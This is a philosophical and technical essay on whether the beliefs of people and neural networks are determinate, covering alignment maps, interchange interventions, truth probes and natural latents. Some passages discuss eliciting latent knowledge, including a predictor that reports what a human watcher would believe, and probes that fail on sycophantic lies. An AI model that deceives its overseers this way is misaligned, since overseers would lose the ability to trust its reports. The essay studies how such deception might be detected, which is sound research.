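Lewis wanted *S* to return a single interpretation, or close to it. Donald Davidson, who introduced the term "radical interpretation" in 1973, accepted several. Davidson's interpreter knows only how speakers behave, including which sentences they hold true in which circumstances. The interpreter assigns truth conditions to their sentences systematically, so that the speakers turn out to be consistent and mostly right. Davidson accepted that this leaves open what individual words refer to, and he compared the different interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

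The comparison is helpful because we know exactly how the two scales are related:

*F* = 1.8*C* + 32.

Davidson thought the facts about a speaker are those that all acceptable interpretations preserve, just as the facts about temperature are those that both the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales preserve. For example, both scales preserve the fact that the air warms by the same amount from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius as from 20 to 30.

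Interpretations related in this way don't truly conflict, because we can convert one into the other. A proxy function is one such conversion rule, and the shift in velocity that relates the two manuals for the Newtonian physicist is another.

This won't reconcile two reporters that give opposite answers about whether the diamond is in the room. The person asking already means something by "The diamond is in the room", and both reporters are supposed to answer in that sense, as if both had to give a temperature in Celsius. So no conversion can make one reporter's "yes" agree with the other's "no".

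In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. On his view, beliefs are patterns in behavior, which we use to predict what people will do without knowing anything about their neurons. Two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behavior. Dennett thought both patterns could be equally real, even if they led to different predictions, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the system's real beliefs.

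Suppose two people interpret a chess program by ascribing different goals to it, and each correctly predicts 900 of its next 1,000 moves. If they never fail on the same move, they disagree about 200 moves. These disagreements are real, and each time the program's move shows who was right. Yet the two are equally accurate overall, and both can treat their failures as noise.

Such a tie is weaker evidence of indeterminacy than two perfect interpretations would be. It resembles the compromises Lewis was willing to accept. Someone who worked out when each interpretation fails could combine them into a more accurate but more complicated one. Dennett let the observer decide, on practical grounds, how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. So if the more accurate interpretation exists, someone who wants to predict what the program will do next has a good reason to prefer it, but Dennett would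 not call it the only correct one.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's problem to AI systems. For a neural network, *P* includes the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers aims for *thought logging*, a running list of the system's most important *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs and desires. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

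Researchers can collect nearly all the computational facts, but they don't have a complete rule for deriving attitudes from them. Chalmers finds two principles in most existing theories. On the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, so a unit that fires in response to cats represents cats. On the *use* principle, a state represents whatever it directs further processing and behavior toward, so if amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats.

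Kenneth Li and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in a study that Chalmers describes. They trained a network to play Othello, then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell which squares held which tiles. The probes succeeded, so the activations carried information about the board. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to that for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile there, so it also used the information.

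Chalmers describes another study that comes close to what Evans asked for. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to recognize names and another to recognize countries, and used a third to find which name the network had bound to which country. Together, these probes could extract the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. An interpretation built this way has to explain how the network combines concepts, not just correlate activations with whole sentences.

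Neither principle is enough alone. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use works better for those concepts but often leaves "many indeterminacies". Another difficulty is that two identical networks in different places could have different beliefs if, as many philosophers think, what "water" refers to depends on which liquid is in the speaker's surroundings. Chalmers suggests that a log could often avoid this problem by recording something like "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

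Chalmers answers about a dozen objections but doesn't consider whether two conflicting logs could be equally correct. A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), raises this problem, arguing that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpreting a system. The log would then depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract calls this radical underdetermination, but it is indeterminacy if there is no unique sequence of beliefs to recover. The abstract suggests either rejecting the view that the best interpretation fixes a system's attitudes or defending stricter constraints. Chalmers could take the first option, since he also relies on information. The abstract doesn't give an example of two conflicting logs for a real system, so its objection is only as strong as Quine's and Davidson's general arguments.

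In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object instead that looking inside a network provides too little evidence. A probe that seems to detect whether the network represents a sentence as true might be detecting whether experts widely believe it, since nearly the same sentences in the training data have both properties. Probes also have trouble distinguishing belief from *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on in a particular situation. When lives are at stake, an engineer may accept that a bridge is unsafe without believing it. To tell the two apart, Friedman and Duede propose observing how a system behaves as the evidence and the practical stakes change.

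These are mostly problems of underdetermination. Researchers can test a probe on sentences the experts were wrong about, and they can raise the stakes and see whether the system still relies on the claim. Friedman and Duede also mention that probes on the Othello network give very different results depending on whether researchers label the board by black and white or by "mine" and "yours". The two descriptions don't conflict, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The network may still use one more directly, and experiments can show which.

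### Is the added constraint a fact or a choice?

Quine could accept that all these constraints are useful but deny that they make one interpretation correct, as he did with linguists' preference for short translations of short words. If George reads him correctly, someone who picks the more natural of two pairings that fit a foreigner's behavior has made a reasonable choice between correct translations, but hasn't learned anything more about the foreigner.

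Lewis thought that the constraints are part of what belief and meaning are. On his view, to believe something just is to be in a state to which the best interpretation assigns that content, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. Williams points out that no interpreter appears in this account. Some followers of Davidson compare meanings to colors, which many philosophers think depend partly on how things look to well-placed observers. Lewis's account doesn't make meaning depend on anyone's judgment in that way.

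The rule itself could still be a choice. Suppose one community takes naturalness into account when it ascribes beliefs, and another doesn't. They agree on every physical fact about Karl but say conflicting things about what he believes. They seem to disagree only about how to use the word "believes". Lewis can accept this and reply that we are asking about belief in *our* sense. On this reply, there is a fact about what Karl believes, and no individual interpreter gets to choose it, but it depends on a concept we might not have had.

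This reply works only if the constraint is part of our concept. Charity and rationalization plausibly are part of it, since it would be odd to say that someone had beliefs and desires unrelated to their evidence or actions. Naturalness is more doubtful. Lewis insisted in 1974 that the constraints be platitudes of common sense and said that bringing in esoteric science would change the subject, but most people who ascribe beliefs have never thought about how long it takes to define a property in terms of fundamental physics. Lewis could say that they tacitly favor natural properties and leave it to physicists to discover which those are, but he would need evidence from how people interpret each other.

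The case for a choice is stronger for neural networks, because Lewis took his constraints from a common-sense theory of persons, and nobody has an equally settled theory of what networks believe. Chalmers recommends designing new concepts, "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), whose proposal Friedman and Duede discuss, require a belief-like state in a language model to be generally accurate, to cohere with other such states, to work the same way across subjects, and to guide the model's output. People who design such a concept choose its constraints, but not how many interpretations of a particular network will satisfy them. Unlike Quine's linguist, they can construct some of the candidate interpretations and check whether they satisfy the constraints.

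## How many mappings fit a network whose every weight is known

Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers who study a neural network can read and change everything inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to a physicist who can see every particle and move it at will. Even with this access, researchers usually don't know how the network solves its task.

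If several mappings from human concepts to a network's variables fit, the reason can't be that researchers are unable to see inside.

### Two maps for one small network

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A toy network can compute it with two hidden neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs, so *h*₁ = *A* + *B*. The second has activation *h*₂ = *A* + *B* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

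| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An *alignment map* pairs a network's activations with the values of variables in a simpler, human-readable model. One simple model of XOR is "at least one input is 1, but not both". We can map *h*₁ to the variable "at least one" and *h*₂ to the variable "both", with a cutoff of 0.5 for each.

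The table shows that *h*₂ goes along with "both", but not that the network uses it that way. Researchers test this with an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a source input, say 0 and 1, and record *h*₂, which is 0.
2. Run it on a base input, say 1 and 1, which gives *h*₁ = 2 and *h*₂ = 1.
3. Before the last step, overwrite *h*₂ with the recorded 0. The output is now 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1.
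4. Make the same swap in the simple model. "At least one" is still true, but "both" is now false, so the model's answer is also 1.

A map's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the simple model agree. This map scores 100%, no matter which variable we swap or which inputs we choose.

Another map also scores 100%. Let *z* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. In the matching simple model, the hidden layer computes whether the inputs differ, and the last step only copies the answer. To swap *z*, we convert the activations into *z* and *h*₂, replace *z* with its value for the source input, and convert back. With the same source and base as before, *z* becomes 1 while *h*₂ stays at 1. Converting back gives *h*₁ = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1, as the model predicts.

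The maps differ on whether the network computes XOR in its hidden layer or in its last step. One might object that the second map is illegitimate because it does the subtraction that the network does only later, and because it sets *h*₁ to 3, which no input produces. Neither lowers the map's accuracy score.

### Counting the mappings

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the mappings for networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways, following the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the algorithms networks run.

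In one search, researchers started from the network and listed every *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each of these circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a cutoff above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. They accepted a set of labels if the gates gave the right values whenever the circuit ran on ordinary inputs. The average circuit had 535.8 acceptable sets of labels.

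The other search started from two candidate algorithms for XOR, looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables, and tested those neurons with interchange interventions. It found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, even after redundant versions were removed. Each algorithm fit the network in more than one place.

They repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute simple logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings (those left after removing the redundant ones) rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. The search skipped the largest circuits, so the true circuit counts may be higher.

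In networks with three-neuron layers trained to compute several gates at once, both counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear further change. This is some reason to doubt that the counts for toy networks apply to language models, which use the same neurons for a huge variety of tasks.

Méloux and colleagues accept that doubt, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, so the result is little evidence about the effect of size.

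Their criteria are also looser than those of *causal abstraction*, the mathematical theory behind interchange interventions. The full theory requires a mapping to account for all the network's states, and requires a causal reason for leaving out any component. Méloux and colleagues expect stricter criteria like these to help. They don't expect a simple preference for the smallest circuit to help, since rejecting an explanation because it has one more neuron than another seems arbitrary.

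### Maps that can do anything

The maps in those searches were simple, with separate neurons for each variable and a cutoff between 0 and 1. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof makes five assumptions:

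- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The argument relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them and compute any variable in the algorithm. And if every output can be produced by some pattern of activations, the map can turn the result of any swap into a pattern that produces the algorithm's answer. These maps can do all of the network's computation in advance, while the map for *z* did only a little of it.

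In practice, researchers have to learn a map from examples, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether this was possible. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With complicated maps, it fit Pythia language models of every size they tried with perfect accuracy, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. It also fit the two smallest models after training, though less accurately, even though those models never learned the task.

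Accuracy that high on an untrained model can't be evidence of what the model learned. The maps also had low accuracy on test sentences with names that did not appear in the training sentences.

This check catches maps that have memorized their training examples, but it doesn't rule out the maps that the theorem proves exist, which fit every possible input whether or not anyone could learn them. However, the theorem covers only swaps that use values some input would produce, perhaps after other such swaps, so it doesn't apply to experiments that set activations to arbitrary values or erase some of them.

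Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but not bend it. Some evidence supports this restriction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps became accurate only as the model learned the task, whereas the most complicated maps were almost perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although some small networks do.

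Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable with the policy. They cite studies suggesting that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. They also say that without the restriction, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy.

### Probes for truth

Eliciting latent knowledge would be much easier if researchers could find the activations that track what a model takes to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed finding them by their consistency. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe reads the model's activations and gives each text a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No". Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

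(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The hope was that few features of a language model other than truth would behave this way.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h* makes the first term (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect score by tracking only whether the number of letters is even.

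The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each movie review in a set, and gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. When the text included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

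Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have similar trouble, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs are fairly consistent. They also noted that nobody had a well-defined procedure for labeling what a model itself knows.

Later studies mostly train probes on statements that people have labeled true or false, then test them on other kinds of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they got nearly every negated sentence wrong, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. This would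 happen if they detected only whether the city and country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Probes for arithmetic worked only in later layers, and asking the model to judge whether statements were correct changed the direction the probes found in its activations.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions track truth across many subjects and others only within one. Its probes worked well across most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions for correct answers on different tasks were nearly at right angles, which would explain why a probe trained on one task often fails on another.

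These results are evidence against a single truth direction that is easy to find. They are weaker evidence about belief because, as Friedman and Duede pointed out, a probe trained on such labels may detect what experts believe. A probe that scores perfectly could therefore be either a direct translator or a human simulator. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes an untrue statement from a lie, which requires that the speaker know the correct answer. Eliciting latent knowledge depends on that distinction, which truth labels alone don't capture.

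### Mappings that another experiment would separate

We can sort the surplus mappings by what it would take to eliminate them. For many, an ordinary experiment would be enough. Méloux and colleagues list 24 sets of labels for one circuit in another XOR network. Two of these sets agree on every neuron except the last. In one, the last neuron outputs 1 whenever its first input is 0. In the other, its second input must also be 1. They differ only when both inputs to that neuron are 0, which never happens when the circuit runs normally. An experimenter could eliminate one of the two sets by setting both inputs to 0 and checking the neuron's output.

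Linear maps can also be wrong in ways that further experiments reveal. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. A linear map can define a variable that lies halfway between the verb direction and the neuron's direction. Swapping this variable's value between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" also moves the activations along the verb direction, which can change "is" to "are". The verb's number then seems to depend on the subject's gender, although in the model it does not.

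Researchers have found mappings like this in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear map seemed to locate a variable for whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Swapping the variable's value changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, which is the sum without the carry. But when the researchers erased the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on those dimensions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

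Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a similar mistake, which is to infer that neurons hold facts about capital cities because the model does worse without them. Setting 12 chosen neurons in a small Qwen model to zero reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital also made almost no difference, so these neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any such question.

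He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general condition for when experiments can settle a claim about how a network works. Let *D* be the information that each trial of the best available experiment provides for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. To establish the claim with at most a probability α of error, one needs on average at least

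log(1/α) / *D*

trials. If *D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

Whether *D* is zero depends on what the experimenter can set and record. One study built two networks with very different wiring that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay, so trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never distinguish them. Recording a single interior neuron distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The study also established 220 of 223 claims about circuits and their sizes in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. However, a typical claim was that *some* set of at most, say, three components carries the answer, which can be true even if several sets do.

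The banana probes, the early-layer truth probes and the maps that failed on new names are also examples of ordinary underdetermination, as Chomsky would have expected. In each case, several mappings fit the first set of data, and more data showed that some of them were wrong. Most of the cases that researchers have examined further are of this kind.

### Mappings that only outside facts would separate

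Other mappings match on everything inside the network and everything it would do, but differ on what its states mean. Suppose a predictor has a state that responds in the same way to diamonds and to glass copies that look identical on camera. If the state means "diamond", the predictor is mistaken whenever a thief leaves a copy, but if it means "diamond or perfect copy", the predictor is right. We can't use camera footage or any intervention on the network to decide between these meanings, because the network responds to both objects in the same way.

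The network's training history might settle what the state means. If all the training footage showed real diamonds, one could argue that training produced the state because the state tracked diamonds, and that it therefore means "diamond". Quine's test for "no fact of the matter" fixes all physical facts, including past ones, so it allows this kind of evidence. People can still disagree about whether the past affects what a state means now. If it does, the choice between the two meanings is merely underdetermined for someone who has the weights but not the history; otherwise it is indeterminate.

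The consistency test for knowledge needs outside facts for a simpler reason. A probe with a perfect score would still have a perfect score if we reversed all its answers, so the test doesn't determine which end of a direction is "true". The method's developers chose the end that agreed with the correct answers more than half the time. Those answers, such as that cats are mammals, are facts about the world outside the network. Internal evidence might also settle which end is which, for example if pushing the activations toward one end made the model assert the statement.

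None of these experiments tested whether training history can single out one mapping. Méloux and colleagues found several mappings in networks that happened to compute a logic gate before any training, but those networks have no training history. They found fewer mappings in networks that learned more gates, but those networks also ended up with different weights, which could explain the drop, so it isn't evidence that training history matters.

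### Mappings that no physical fact separates

Finally, some mappings seem to fit all the physical facts equally well. For the XOR network with the 24 sets of labels, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR and found that four fit. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "it is false that both or neither are 1", use exactly the same neurons. The neuron that stands for "not both" in the first formula stands for "both" in the second, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are related in the same way.

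Some of the 24 sets of labels differ only in their cutoffs. One neuron has three levels of activation, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. With a cutoff of −0.003 it stands for "not both", and with a cutoff of 0.321 it stands for "neither". Both labels are true of the neuron, and no experiment could show that it really stands for one rather than the other.

We should expect this from the mathematics. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if a high-level model exactly fits a network, it also fits any version of the network made by relabeling its states one to one. An exact fit therefore doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), more than one alignment map can exist between a detailed model and a simpler one, even when both models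 are fixed.

By Quine's test, there is no fact about which of these mappings is correct, at least where they conflict, but they hardly conflict. If you know whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, you can work out whether exactly one is. The two maps for the toy network therefore never give different answers to a question about the inputs, and neither do the four formulas. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This is a weaker requirement than Quine's, so most of the extra explanations they find are no evidence about whether a network could have two conflicting sets of beliefs. Relabelings, like proxy functions, leave every answer about the diamond unchanged.

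Circuits in real language models often differ just as harmlessly. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits extracted with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, although they looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, a shared core gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extraction method keeps only some of the redundant connections, and small differences in the data change which ones it keeps. Probably no fact singles out one of these circuits as the correct one, even though there is a fact about what they all compute.

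Yavuz found redundancy among neurons as well. When a model is asked a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character can make it prefer "Simba". For 3 of 10 such riddles in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third, two non-overlapping groups of neurons each had this effect on their own. If either group can change the answer, it is a mistake to ask which one is responsible.

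Not all rival circuits are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its rival circuits differ in function. Further experiments could show which of them describes the model better, so the choice between them is underdetermined rather than indeterminate.

The unrestricted maps could seriously conflict. Suppose that the SmartVault's predictor meets the five assumptions of the theorem. One algorithm for predicting the video computes whether the diamond is in the room as an intermediate step. Another computes whether a person watching the video would think so, and someone labels that variable "the diamond is in the room". Both algorithms can predict the same video because their last steps can reuse the rest of the input. By the theorem, each has an alignment map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. When a thief leaves a fake diamond, the answer is "no" under the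 first map and "yes" under the second, and more footage can't distinguish the maps because both already fit all possible footage.

Those interchange interventions are too weak a test to be the only standard, since complicated maps can pass it on models that have learned nothing. If they were the only standard, there would be no fact about which map is correct. Quine's conclusion would then hold even for an investigator who can see everything inside the network, and it would not depend on behaviorism.

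A limit on how complicated a map can be is stricter, but like Lewis's preference for natural properties, it raises the question of whether the limit is a fact about representation or our own choice. The comparison with untrained models gives some reason to think it isn't just a choice. Linear maps improved as the Pythia model learned, so they were at least partly measuring something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. None of these studies found two simple maps for a real network that pass tests by both interchange interventions and erasure but give different answers about something like the diamond.

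## When two world models share a translation

Even if a network allows many mappings overall, there may be some variables that anyone can recover from any good model of the same world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) tries to identify such variables. It starts from Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. The paper calls this indeterminacy, but on its own it is only underdetermination, since it concerns what the predictions leave open. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a shorter piece on the same idea, accepts that there might be no faithful mapping between a person's concepts and a network's, but doesn't expect this.

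### Variables that any good model determines

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the models agree on the probability of every combination of observed values. Each model also has a *latent* variable, *A* in Alice's and *B* in Bob's, which nobody observes directly and which explains how the observations are related. For example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the detailed states of two distant portions of gas in one container, and *A* could be the temperature.

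*A* is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *A*, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone determines *A*, so *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion of the gas by examining another, and measuring either portion reveals the temperature.

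Wentworth and Lorell prove that if *A* is a natural latent and *B* satisfies mediation, then *A* is a function of *B*. So if temperature is a natural latent and the variables in Bob's model satisfy mediation, some rule will compute the temperature from those variables, even if none of them represents temperature.

When the conditions hold exactly, mediation makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent once *B* is fixed, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both always equal *A*. Independent quantities that could vary would sometimes differ, so *A* cannot vary once *B* is fixed.

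*Natural Latents* also proves a converse. If *A* satisfies mediation and Alice wants a guarantee covering every model Bob might have, then *A* must also satisfy redundancy. Bob could use *X*₁ as the latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are trivially independent given *X*₁. So *A* must be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same reasoning, of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition. A reader commenting on the paper noted that the converse has to assume mediation, because otherwise *A* could be a constant, which is a function of anything.

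If *B* is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values. The shared observations determine which labels correspond. To find the temperature that matches a value of *B*, we can apply *f*₁ to any state of the gas that Bob's model predicts for that value.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Let ε_med be the error in mediation for *B*, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about *A* that remains after seeing only one of the observations. Someone who knows *B* is then uncertain about *A* by at most

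ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Let *B* be the coin's bias and *A* the more common side in the first batch. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero.

The first batch's flips determine its winner, which the second batch can only predict. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in serious doubt only if the chance of heads is between 0.47 and 0.53. This happens about 6% of the time and then leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty, so ε_red should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the winner to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

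The winning side isn't a natural latent, because the batches remain related once we know it. If heads won the first batch by 900 to 100, it probably won the second by a similar margin. But the first half of the theorem requires only that *A* be redundant, so the result still applies. The bias comes closer to being a natural latent if we round it coarsely enough that we can determine the rounded value from either batch. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the bias's tenth decimal place, because 1,000 flips give almost no information about it.

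Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. For example, two imprecise thermometers in one room have unrelated errors, so the true temperature satisfies mediation, but neither reading determines it. An exact natural latent exists only if the observations are independent given some quantity that each of them fully determines. Wentworth and Lorell expect the useful cases to be approximate. Their error bound grows with the number of observations, so they recommend grouping many small observations into a few large blocks, as Carol did with the flips.

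### Matching embeddings without examples

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks contain such variables. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality. Their main evidence was that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. If a vision model represents two photographs as similar, a language model tends to represent their captions as similar too.

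Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested the stronger claim that a program can learn to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models usually give the same text unrelated lists.

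Their method, vec2vec, starts with one model's embeddings of a million short passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. A network learns to convert both kinds of embedding into a shared format and from there into either model's format. Training penalizes it in three main ways:

- A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec incurs a penalty when it succeeds.
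- Translating an embedding into the other format and back should return the original.
- Embeddings that were similar before translation should be similar afterward, and dissimilar ones should stay dissimilar.

To test the result, they translated the embedding of a new passage and looked for the closest match among 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. Across all 20 directions between five text models, vec2vec found the same passage at least 82% of the time. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, share the base model BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation. The results are more impressive for models with different bases, whose untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time. In one such pair, dropping either the second or the third penalty reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%.

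The method also had clear failures. Jha and colleagues had trained it on search queries and Wikipedia answers, and on hospital records its accuracy between models with different bases ranged from 1% to 60%. Its accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unreliable. For one pair with different bases, only 3 of 15 random starting points led to 80% accuracy within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair with the same base. Jha and colleagues therefore reported the best of several attempts.

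A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task. A linear map is unlikely to create a match where none exists, unlike the unrestricted maps that can fit any algorithm to any network.

### Agreement about categories, not details

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbors according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbors according to a language model, then counted how many were the same. Better language models had more neighbors in common with the vision model.

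In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with many more pictures. For one pair of models, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 pictures but 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have other vehicles as its neighbors because nothing closer is available. In a large one, its neighbors in the vision model are cars in the same pose, while its caption's neighbors in the language model are captions about the same make of car. As the collection grew, two vision models, or two language models, continued to agree much better than a vision model and a language model did. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors, agreement between vision and language models stayed steady.

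So the models largely share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Newer language models that did better on reasoning tests also didn't follow the earlier upward trend in agreement with vision models. Another paper, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming". That word seems fair for broad categories but too strong for details.

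A second dispute is about how much of the measured similarity is due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. They corrected for this by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring the resulting scores. After the correction, measures that use all the distances at once no longer showed convergence, but the overlap between neighbors still did.

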